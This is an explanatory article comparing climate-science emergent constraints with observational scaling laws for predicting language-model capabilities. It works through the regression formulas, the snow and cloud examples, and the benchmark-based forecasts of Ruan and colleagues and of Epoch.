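# Emergent constraints in climate science and observational scaling laws for AI capabilities

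## Predicting what cannot yet be measured by comparing models

An emergent constraint is an estimate of some property of the future climate, such as how far the planet will eventually warm, that scientists make by comparing a few dozen climate models. They look for something measurable today that rises and falls with the unknown property from model to model, measure it in the real world, and use the relationship to estimate the unknown property. Similarly, an observational scaling law in AI research predicts how well a language model will do at a difficult task from its scores on standard tests, using the pattern across many existing models.

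Climate scientists have used this method since the early 2000s and have seen many of the relationships they found weaken when new climate models arrived. The AI version got its name only in 2024. How much of the climate experience carries over to AI depends on what the two kinds of model are and why researchers in each field can't directly measure what they want to know.

### Climate models and climate sensitivity

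A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice from physical laws, including conservation of energy and the equations of fluid motion. It divides the planet into grid cells, typically about 100 km across. It calculates the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each cell, then moves forward about half an hour and repeats the calculation, through decades or centuries of simulated time. The code for a global model often exceeds a million lines, according to Carbon Brief's *How do climate models work?* (2018).

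Most clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, so a climate model cannot simulate them directly. Modellers instead write a simplified formula, called a parameterisation. It takes the average conditions in a cell and calculates how much water vapour condenses there, what share of that water falls as rain, and how much of the rain evaporates on the way down. Physics does not determine which formula is right. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) explains that several are usually defensible. Groups working independently choose different ones.

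The choice matters because of feedbacks, which are changes that warming causes and that then add to the warming or reduce it. When Arctic sea ice melts, for instance, it exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and warms the region further. The effect of clouds is harder to work out. Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, high clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat, and a warmer climate changes the amount of cloud, its height and its mix of ice and water all at once. The net effect of these changes on warming is called the cloud feedback. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), write that it has long been the biggest source of uncertainty in climate projections. They are now confident that clouds will add to the warming overall, but less certain by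 how much.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) combines the effects of all these feedbacks into one number, the eventual rise in global surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Such a doubling would make the Earth absorb more energy than it emits, and the surface would warm until the two balanced again.

Scientists cannot directly measure how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, because it has not happened yet. The warming so far, which Allan and colleagues put at about 1.1 °C since 1850, is a poor guide because particles from air pollution have offset part of the greenhouse warming and the ocean is still responding to past increases in carbon dioxide.

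A climate model takes thousands of simulated years to reach full equilibrium. Modellers therefore usually quadruple the carbon dioxide, run the model for 150 years, extrapolate to the temperature at which the energy imbalance would vanish, and scale the result back to a doubling. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, cite an estimate that this method gives values about 6 per cent too low. Williamson and colleagues cite a comparison with longer runs in which the true values were higher by a median of 17 per cent. A climate model's sensitivity is therefore known only approximately, though much better than the Earth's.

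Models are only comparable if they run the same experiments. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised these shared experiments for four decades, and its numbered phases serve as generations of climate models. CMIP7 is now under way, and its first runs took place in spring 2026. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 modelling centres to take part. Published work on emergent constraints mainly uses CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

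The CMIP5 models' ECS ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. The newer CMIP6 models treat cloud physics in more detail, and their range is wider, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The IPCC's assessment, which combines several kinds of evidence, gives a best estimate of 3 °C and at least a 90 per cent chance that ECS is between 2 and 5 °C.

Weather forecasters can narrow a spread like this by testing their models repeatedly. Williamson and colleagues give the example of hurricanes, where forecasters run several models, wait for the storm, see which parameterisations did best, and rebuild the models accordingly. Over many storms, the forecasts improve. Climate scientists can't do the same because there is only one future climate, and people want to know about it beforehand. Emergent constraints are an attempt to get around this by testing the models on something that has already happened and is related to the future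 change being predicted.

### Language models, benchmarks and training compute

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which developers set by training. The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts a huge body of text as well as possible. The remaining prediction error is the pretraining loss. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good answers and successful actions, and does not affect the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage as the one where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

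Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate for pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments). The experiments in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) went up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10²² operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a limit nearly three thousand times higher.

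A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. One of the best known, MMLU, tests general knowledge, and random guessing earns 25 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. Scores then levelled off. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A benchmark of this kind separates models well only in the middle of its range, because models of quite different ability get almost the same score near the bottom and near the top.

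Running a benchmark like MMLU is cheap, but many of the capabilities that people worry about or hope for cost far more to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon: recruit novices, have them simulate the main steps with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

Software work is less alarming but also expensive to test. The evaluation organisation METR measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses this measure using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Testers have to find out how long people take on such tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that no human succeeded on some of them, so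 the human time is an estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR researchers, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Sometimes a capability cannot be measured because the model does not exist yet. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run would like to know what the resulting model will be able to do. The established method is to fit a compute scaling law, which means training several small models of the same design, plotting their loss against training compute, and extending the curve. This predicts loss well, but loss does not directly measure what a user would call a capability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently on practical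 tasks, and that only a minority of scaling laws for such tasks extrapolate reliably. Some capabilities also appear rather suddenly as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these are hard to predict because small models below the threshold all perform alike, so there is no trend to extend.

Compute scaling laws also require training models, which most researchers cannot afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed using around a hundred models that others had already trained, and predicting difficult capabilities from standard benchmark scores. Much like climate scientists, AI researchers who use this method work with a collection of models that they did not design as an experiment.

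### Reading a scatter of models

Suppose thirty imaginary climate models are plotted on a graph, with one dot per model. The horizontal axis shows how readily low clouds thin out in each model when the sea surface is warmer than usual. This is the predictor, which can also be observed on Earth. The vertical axis shows the model's ECS, which is the target. In the models at the lower left, clouds hardly react and the planet warms by about 2 K, while in those at the upper right, clouds thin easily and the warming is closer to 5 K. The rest form a loose band in between. This pattern is called an emergent relationship, and it appears only when many models are compared.

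The regression line is the straight line through the band that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the dots. The correlation, r, describes how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear pattern. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the line accounts for. With one predictor, R² is r squared, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in ECS unexplained.

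A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the predictor and target had no linear relationship. It depends heavily on the number of models. For r = 0.7, it is about 2 in 100,000 with thirty models and about 1 in 40 with ten. Anyone who tried forty useless predictors on those ten models should therefore expect about one to correlate this strongly. The textbook calculation also assumes that the models are independent. Schlund and colleagues make this assumption because other studies do, but they acknowledge that it is false, since some modelling groups share code and some contribute several models.

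A prediction interval is the range in which a new dot should fall with a given probability, often two in three in the climate literature. It accounts for uncertainty in the line's position and for the scatter of dots around the line. It widens towards the edges of the plot and beyond, because an error in the slope shifts the line more at points farther from the middle of the dots.

### The shared procedure

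With those terms in hand, both fields' method comes down to four steps.

1. Collect models. Climate scientists take a CMIP generation, or as much of it as has the necessary data. Ruan and colleagues assembled 77 pretrained language models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that share a design and differ mainly in size.
2. Fit the target on the predictor. Every model in the collection needs a value for both. Ordinary linear regression is the usual choice in climate science. Ruan and colleagues first condense several benchmark scores into a few weighted combinations, the principal components, and fit an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent.
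3. Measure the predictor for the case of interest. For the climate this means satellite records, thermometers and other observations. For an AI model it means running the benchmarks or, if the model does not exist yet, estimating its scores from the compute its developer plans to use.
4. Read off the target at that value of the predictor, with an interval around it.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Someone with a new model's benchmark scores could therefore make a fair estimate of its time horizon without timing human programmers.

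The two fields differ at the third step. In climate science, the relationship found across models is applied to the real Earth, which has no grid cells or parameterisations and may contain processes that every model leaves out. The Earth could therefore lie off the line even if thirty models fit it perfectly. Applying the relationship requires assuming that the Earth belongs with the models in the relevant respect, which statisticians discuss under the name of exchangeability. The regression cannot test that assumption because the Earth's value for the predicted quantity has not yet been measured.

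In AI, the case of interest is usually another language model. It comes from a broadly similar training process, it can be tested on the same benchmarks, and researchers can soon check the prediction. Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its 174 points on the Epoch index were more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. That trend is a simpler kind of forecast because it runs over time instead of across predictors, but climate scientists cannot check a prediction of ECS as quickly. The disadvantage in AI is that the next language model tends to be stronger than all those in the collection, where the prediction interval is wider, whereas the Earth's observed value often falls among those of the climate models.

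Sometimes the AI target is a capability in real use, such as whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, rather than a score on biology questions. The analogy is weaker in these cases because the target can't be measured even for existing language models. Modellers can find a climate model's ECS by doubling the carbon dioxide in the simulation, but nobody can run the corresponding experiment with a weapon. Researchers have to plot a substitute, such as results from the simulated exercise with novices. The gap between that substitute and real use is much like the gap between climate models and the Earth.

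## How an emergent constraint is calculated

Snow is the simplest example. Like sea ice, it covers a darker surface, so its melting adds to the warming. Climate scientists call this the snow albedo feedback, where albedo is the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects. Nobody can yet measure how strong this feedback will be over the next century or two, but snow also melts every spring, and satellites have recorded that melting many times. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future* (Hall and Qu, 2006) compared spring melting with melting under long-term warming across 17 climate models of the CMIP3 generation.

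### Spring melt and long-term melt

Hall and Qu first split the feedback into parts. The extra sunlight that the planet absorbs per degree of warming, because of changes in snow, is the product of three things:

incoming sunlight × change in the planet's albedo per unit change in surface albedo × loss of surface albedo per degree of warming

The middle term depends on the atmosphere, which absorbs and scatters some of the light on its way down and back up. In most models, a given change in surface albedo changes the planet's albedo, as seen from space, by about half as much, and they agree on this to within 10 per cent. The last term depends on the snow and the land, and it varies threefold from model to model, so Hall and Qu concentrated on it.

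They calculated it twice for each model, over land north of 30° N. For the predictor, they divided the change in albedo from April to May by the change in temperature, using the model's average 20th-century climate. For the target, they compared the model's average April in the 20th century with its average April in the 22nd, and again divided the change in albedo by the change in temperature. Both numbers are in per cent of albedo per degree, and both are negative because albedo falls as temperature rises.

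The 17 dots lie close to a straight line, with an r² of 0.92. The slope is also nearly one, which is unusual. A model that loses 1 per cent of albedo per degree in spring loses roughly 1 per cent per degree over two centuries, so the spring value is a fair prediction of the long-term value.

Hall and Qu estimated the real spring value from nearly 20 years of satellite measurements of albedo and temperatures from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. Three models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had a feedback that was clearly too weak, and three had one that was too strong by at most 20 per cent. If the relationship holds for the Earth, the eleven models with too weak a spring feedback also underestimate the future feedback.

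Hall and Qu did not turn this into a numerical forecast, partly because they couldn't quantify all the errors in the satellite data. The satellites measured reflected light in a single visible channel, so the albedo across all wavelengths depended on an assumed conversion. Still, for the models with the weakest feedback to be right, the satellites would have to overstate the drop in albedo from April to May by a factor of two. Bowman (2018) later did the full calculation, with a statistical treatment of the observational error, and obtained a prediction interval of −1.25 to −0.58 per cent per degree, whose ends still differ by a factor of about two.

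Williamson and colleagues plot the relationship for three generations of models (CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6) and find a strong linear pattern in each. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found the relationship as strong in CMIP6 as before, even though the new models' climate sensitivities had changed considerably.

The likely reason is that the predictor and the target measure the same process. Snow adjusts quickly to temperature, so it melts in much the same way whether the warming is seasonal or caused by carbon dioxide. Williamson and colleagues expect a nearly one-to-one relationship for any quantity that adjusts this fast. The differences between models seem to come from the albedo that each modelling group prescribed for deep snow, which correlated with the strength of the feedback in Hall and Qu's preliminary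 results. If a group makes deep snow too dark, melting lowers the albedo less in both an ordinary May and the 22nd century, so the same error affects both the predictor and the target.

The models have not converged on the satellite value. Thackeray and colleagues found that the spread in the spring feedback was largely unchanged from CMIP5 to CMIP6, because a few models that simulate snow cover or surface albedo poorly offset the improvement in many others.

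*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also used seasonal change as a stand-in for climate change, to test climate emulators, which are neural networks that imitate parts of a climate model. In three of four regions, networks with smaller errors when moved from the cool season to the warm one also had smaller errors when moved from the 1980s to the 2020s.

Snow, however, contributes little to the global climate feedback. In CMIP6, northern snow and sea ice together add about 0.25 watts per square metre to the energy the Earth absorbs for each degree of warming, and snow accounts for only about half of that. The cloud feedback, in the same units, ranges from −0.36 to 1.17 across the models, so narrowing the range of ECS requires constraining the cloud feedback.

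### Low clouds over tropical oceans

If low clouds over tropical oceans reflect less sunlight as the sea warms, the dark water below absorbs more, which adds to the warming. *Constraints on Climate Sensitivity from Space-Based Measurements of Low-Cloud Reflection* (Brient and Schneider, 2016) reports that differences in this reflection account for more than half of the variance in ECS among the models studied.

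Their predictor is the change in the sunlight these clouds reflect when the sea surface below is one degree warmer than usual for the time of year. They calculated it from month-to-month and year-to-year variations in satellite data and in each model's simulation of the recent past. In the satellite data, reflection falls by 0.96 ± 0.22 per cent per degree (90 per cent confidence range). Across the models, the predictor has a correlation of −0.67 with ECS. The correlation is negative because models whose clouds lose the most reflection tend to warm the most eventually.

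Brient and Schneider weighted each model by how well it reproduced the satellite measurement, then looked at the ECS of the most heavily weighted models, rather than reading ECS off a regression line. In EARTH Magazine's *Cloud feedbacks drive climate sensitivity*, Schneider described the question as "What's the climate sensitivity of the models that do reproduce observations well?" The study used 15 years of satellite data and 29 models. It found a most likely value of about 4.0 K, which is 1 K above the IPCC's later best estimate, and that a value below 2.3 K was very unlikely.

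Weighting does not assume a straight-line relationship, but it relies heavily on the few models near the observation and gives no weight to ECS values that no model has. Regression uses all the models, including those that simulate clouds badly, and its line can be extended beyond the range of the models, which helps only if the relationship really is straight. Most later work uses regression, including Schlund and colleagues' test of this cloud predictor on CMIP6, where the relationship was weaker but still statistically significant.

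The cloud relationship is much looser than the snow relationship. Its r of −0.67 means that the line accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance, against 92 per cent for snow. This is unsurprising, because Hall and Qu used the spring version of a feedback to predict the long-term version of the same feedback, whereas Brient and Schneider used one feedback to predict a total to which many others contribute.

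### The line and its errors

The regression version of the calculation takes only a few formulas, which Schlund and colleagues set out. Suppose there are M models. Model m has predictor x_m and target y_m, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. The least-squares line is

ŷ(x) = a + b·x

with slope b = Σ(x_m − x̄)(y_m − ȳ) / Σ(x_m − x̄)² and intercept a = ȳ − b·x̄. The symbol Σ means a sum over all M models.

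The models do not lie exactly on the line. The residual error s measures their typical vertical distance from it:

s² = Σ(y_m − ŷ(x_m))² / (M − 2)

The divisor is M − 2 rather than M because two numbers, a and b, were chosen to fit the same data, so the line fits those points a little too well.

If the Earth behaves like one more model, and its predictor has the value x, then the variance of the prediction is

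σ²(x) = s² · [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_m − x̄)²]

The 1 in the bracket represents the scatter of individual models around the line, which no amount of extra data removes. The 1/M comes from uncertainty in the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty in the slope and makes the interval wider farther from x̄.

All this assumes that x is known exactly, but a satellite gives only an estimate x₀ with an error of its own. The last step therefore considers every value that the true predictor might have. For each one, it takes the distribution of the target at that value, p(y | x), and weights it by the probability of that value given the measurement, p(x | x₀). Adding up the results gives

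p(y | x₀) = ∫ p(y | x) · p(x | x₀) dx

Schlund and colleagues assume that both distributions are bell curves and do the integral numerically. There is also a good shortcut. If the measurement has standard deviation σ_x, the answer is close to a bell curve centred on a + b·x₀ with variance

σ²(x₀) + b²·σ_x²

The slope appears in the second term because it converts an error in the predictor into an error in the target. If the line is steep, even a small measurement error produces a large error in the target.

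The calculation also assumes that, before the measurement, every value of the predictor was equally likely. Because the line relates the predictor to ECS, this makes every value of ECS equally likely too, so 8 K starts out as plausible as 4 K. Schlund and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity. They note that starting instead from broad assumptions about the individual physical processes would lower the estimates somewhat.

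The formulas limit how much any published constraint can narrow a prediction. Even with many models and a perfect measurement, the standard deviation of the prediction is about √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation across the raw models. This ratio is 28 per cent for snow, where r² is 0.92. For the cloud predictor, where r is 0.67, it is 74 per cent, so the regression could remove at most about a quarter of the spread in ECS.

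### An example with twenty models

In an invented example, twenty models have a predictor x with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, in arbitrary units. The regression line is y = 1.2 + 2x, where y is ECS in kelvin, and the residual error s is 0.5 K. A satellite measures x on Earth as 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

1. The central estimate is 1.2 + 2 × 1.1 = 3.4 K.
2. The sum of squares Σ(x_m − x̄)² is 19 × 0.3² = 1.71.
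3. The prediction variance at 1.1 is 0.25 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.01/1.71), or about 0.264. If the measurement were perfect, the standard deviation would be the square root of this, 0.51 K.
4. The measurement error adds 2² × 0.1² = 0.04, for a total of 0.304. The final standard deviation is about 0.55 K.

Without the constraint, the ECS estimate would come only from the spread of the models. Their average ECS is 1.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.2 K. Variation in the predictor contributes 2² × 0.3² = 0.36 to the variance and scatter around the line contributes 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.78 K.

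The constraint raises the estimate by 0.2 K and cuts the standard deviation by about 30 per cent. The two-in-three range, which is common in climate papers, is roughly 2.5 to 3.9 K for the raw models and 2.9 to 3.9 K with the constraint. The measurement made low sensitivities less likely but did almost nothing to rule out high ones, because it also raised the central estimate. This example is fairly favourable to the method, since the line accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in ECS, more than Brient and Schneider's correlation would give.

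Even a perfect satellite would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.51 K, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the line.

### What the method needs

Williamson and colleagues write that, for a constraint to be useful, the models have to differ widely in the predictor. If they all simulated the same cloud response, there would be no line to fit, so the method depends on the models being wrong in different ways. The models should also differ widely in the target, since otherwise there is little uncertainty to reduce.

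The error in the observation has to be small compared with the spread of the models. If the satellite measurement in the example had a standard deviation of 0.3, as large as the spread of the models, the final standard deviation would be 0.80 K, slightly worse than the 0.78 K from ignoring the measurement. This can happen because the calculation assumes beforehand that all values of the predictor are equally likely, which ignores the models' information about which values are plausible. Williamson and colleagues mention a real constraint, on the global cloud feedback, that is of limited use because the observational uncertainty is large relative to the differences between models.

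The observation should also fall well inside the range of the models. If the satellite had measured 1.9, three standard deviations above the models' average, the estimate would be 5.0 K with a standard deviation of about 0.65 K. The formula gives only a modest loss of precision because it accounts for error in the slope of a straight line but not for the possibility that the relationship curves beyond the range of the models.

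All the models have to share the relationship. Williamson and colleagues give the example of a collection in which only half the models include a nitrogen cycle, which affects how much carbon plants take up. The two halves are unlikely to fit on one line. A shared relationship can also stop holding as the climate changes. Sea ice has a seasonal feedback much like that of snow, and across CMIP5 models this seasonal feedback predicts the long-term one. But the relationship starts to break down late in this century, when most of the models have an ice-free Arctic.

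The calculation also assumes that the real climate follows the same relationship as the models. The residual error s doesn't test this assumption, because it measures only how far the models fall from the line fitted to them. For snow, there is a good physical argument that the Earth lies on the line, but the calculation would give an equally precise-looking interval for a predictor without such an argument.

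Finally, the method needs many independent models, mainly to reduce the chance that the line is a fluke. If the predictor had nothing to do with ECS, twenty models would show a relationship this strong less than once in 10,000 tries, but five models would do so about once in ten. The number of models has less effect on the width of the interval. Five models with the same line, residual error and spread in the predictor would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 K, hardly more than the twenty did. With so few models, the distribution should also have fatter tails than a bell curve, but Schlund and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this.

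To account for shared code, some researchers keep only one model from each modelling centre. The remaining models may still be less independent than they look. But models that share much of their code sometimes give very different values for both predictor and target. Williamson and colleagues conclude that it is not always clear how large a correction is needed.

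## How an observational scaling law is calculated

Climate scientists treat shared code as a complication, but an ordinary compute scaling law depends on something like it. It compares models within one family, which share a design and training data, so any difference in performance probably comes from compute. For a model m in family f, trained with C_m operations, the law is

log(E_m) ≈ β_f · log(C_m) + α_f

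where E_m is the model's error and the slope β_f and intercept α_f belong to that family. A straight line between logarithms means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If the first tenfold increase cuts the error from 40 to 30 per cent, the next should cut it to 22.5.

Researchers often predict the logit of a benchmark score Y, which is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), so that the predicted scores stay between 0 and 100 per cent. Scores of 50, 90 and 99 per cent have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. A straight line fitted to the logits becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to scores.

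The slope and intercept have to be fitted separately for each family and benchmark, and most families have only three to five models. Training more models is expensive. Meta's three Llama-2 models took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in total, more than three quarters of them for the largest. Even a fairly large family may not be enough for reliable extrapolation. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated within two families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, and each gave an accurate prediction on one task but not on another.

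Pooling the families would give more points, but the same compute does not produce the same ability in each. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and BBH, a test of reasoning. A developer who changes the mix of training data would therefore need a new set of small models to fit a new curve.

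### Three equations

Ruan and colleagues avoid this by putting a few underlying capabilities between compute and the target. They assume that these capabilities determine every score, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. If model m has capabilities S_m1, S_m2 and S_m3, the assumptions are:

- Benchmarks: B_im ≈ γ_i1·S_m1 + γ_i2·S_m2 + γ_i3·S_m3
- Compute: S_mk ≈ θ_fk·log(C_m) + ν_fk
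- Target: logit(Y_m) ≈ β₁·S_m1 + β₂·S_m2 + β₃·S_m3 + α

Here B_im is the model's score on benchmark i, and k indexes the capabilities. Only the compute equation has parameters that vary by model family, marked by the subscript f. Substituting it into the target equation gives an ordinary scaling law for each family, so the new assumption is that β and α are the same for all families. A family that does well on the benchmarks but badly on the target would violate this assumption.

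The benchmark equation lets Ruan and colleagues calculate the capabilities from benchmark scores. They collected scores for their 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and XWinograd for multilingual ability. Each model is a point in eight-dimensional space. Principal component analysis subtracts the average score on each benchmark and finds the direction in which the points spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A model's position along each direction is a weighted sum of its eight scores, and Ruan and colleagues use these positions as the capabilities.

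The first component accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which may or may not measure more than model size. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

The 97 per cent figure slightly overstates how well the three components summarise the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal spread, so those with a wider range of scores count for more. HellaSwag scores run from about 27 to 89 per cent, but TruthfulQA scores run only from about 32 to 60. The three components could therefore miss much of what TruthfulQA measures and still capture nearly all of the total variance.

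To check the compute equation, they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute within each family. The points lay close to a straight line, with an R² above 0.9, but a few steadily rising points will give a high R² even if the true relationship is somewhat curved. The second and third components generally fit a straight line less closely.

The last step is to fit the target equation by least squares. By default, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and kept the other 30 for testing. The prediction uses a model's benchmark scores and not its compute, so their analysis of models trained to follow instructions could include GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Predicting a planned model's performance also requires estimating its capabilities from the compute equation, which adds another source of error.

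### A prediction worked through

One of the targets was GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with the models answering directly instead of writing out their reasoning. For this target, Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the predictors, leaving seven benchmarks. Each of the three capabilities in the target equation is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the equation can be rewritten with one weight for each score. The table gives the published weights and the scores of two models, where 1 is a perfect score.

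| Benchmark | Weight | Llama-2-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.53 | 0.438 | 0.579 |
| ARC-C | 1.30 | 0.531 | 0.610 |
| HellaSwag | 1.22 | 0.777 | 0.749 |
| Winogrande | 0.75 | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.442 |
| XWinograd | 0.13 | 0.755 | 0.527 |
| HumanEval | 1.92 | 0.128 | 0.494 |

For Llama-2-7B, the weighted scores add up to 3.27. Adding the intercept, −5.97, gives a logit of −2.70, which corresponds to a predicted GSM8K score of about 6 per cent. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the logit is −1.74 and the predicted score is 15 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the difference in logits comes from HumanEval, so Phi-2's higher predicted score on word problems is mostly due to its higher score on programming. Both models were used to fit the formula, so this example shows how the method works but does not test it.

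A logit is hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same prediction. They fit a line through the logits of the Llama-2 models:

logit = 1.09 · log₁₀(C / 10²¹) − 4.77

Solving for C gives 7.9 × 10²² operations for Llama-2-7B, close to its actual training compute of 8.4 × 10²². For Phi-2, it gives 6.0 × 10²³, about 27 times the actual 2.3 × 10²². Phi-2's developers trained it partly on text generated by other models, and the actual figure excludes the compute used to generate that text.

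The equivalent compute also depends on the target. In the published formula for three-digit subtraction, Phi-2 is equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with 8.4 × 10²² operations, a seventh of its value for word problems. This is because the formula gives by far its largest weight to XWinograd, the multilingual benchmark, on which Phi-2 does poorly. Subtraction is unlikely to depend so heavily on multilingual ability, and the weights in such a regression are not reliable explanations of how a model does a task.

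The same units make it easy to compare two ways of using a model. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the GSM8K scores it produced. At Llama-2-7B's compute, the curves give about 6 per cent without chain of thought and 17 per cent with it. At ten times that compute, the amount used for the largest Llama-2 model, they give 17 and 61 per cent, so the technique raises the stronger model's score much more.

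The formula can give a GSM8K score of at most 74 per cent (a logit of 1.04), even with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks. The limit arises because the method uses an S-shaped curve for the target but a straight line for the benchmarks. When benchmark scores level off near 100 per cent, the capability calculated from them also levels off, even if the models continue to improve.

### The parts beside an emergent constraint

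The parts of the calculation closely match those of an emergent constraint. The table compares them with those in the regression version of Brient and Schneider's cloud relationship.

| Part | Cloud constraint | Observational scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Model population | 29 climate models | 77 language models, 47 of them in the fit |
| Predictor | Change in the sunlight that low clouds reflect when the sea is warmer | Three capabilities calculated from benchmark scores |
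| Target | ECS | Score on a harder task |
| Observation | Satellite record of real clouds | Benchmark scores of a model outside the fit |
| Relationship | Straight line | S-shaped curve |

The capabilities depend on which language models are analyzed. With a different set, principal component analysis would find different directions, and the same eight scores would give different capabilities. Brient and Schneider's predictor, by contrast, is a physical quantity, and adding another climate model to the collection would not change its value for the Earth.

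Climate researchers choose one predictor that they have physical reasons to expect will matter. For an observational scaling law, principal component analysis finds the three capabilities without using the target, and regression then estimates how much weight to give each one. This reduces the temptation to try many benchmarks until one happens to correlate with the target, though researchers still have to choose the eight benchmarks.

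Ruan and colleagues' formula also treats benchmark scores as exact, with no counterpart to the satellite's measurement error. But a score would change somewhat with a different sample of questions.

Since the models and most of their benchmark scores already exist, the main expense is measuring the target on every model. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 models, chosen by family to cover the range of capabilities, gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

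### One scale for many benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues need nearly every model to have a score on every benchmark. That is difficult over longer periods, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models do well on all of them, and a model from 2020 may share none with one from 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each model has a single capability A_m, and each benchmark has a difficulty D_b and a slope s_b:

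score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_b·(A_m − D_b)))

On every benchmark, a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50 per cent when capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Capability can therefore keep rising after scores on a particular benchmark have levelled off.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the curve came as close as possible to the known scores, with a small penalty on large values. They did not use release dates or training compute. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

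The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65.

They then used capability to predict a model's time horizon, as measured by METR. They took the models that had both values, fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to capability on about 60 per cent of them, and used the rest for validation. In this fit, each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when the only predictor was GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

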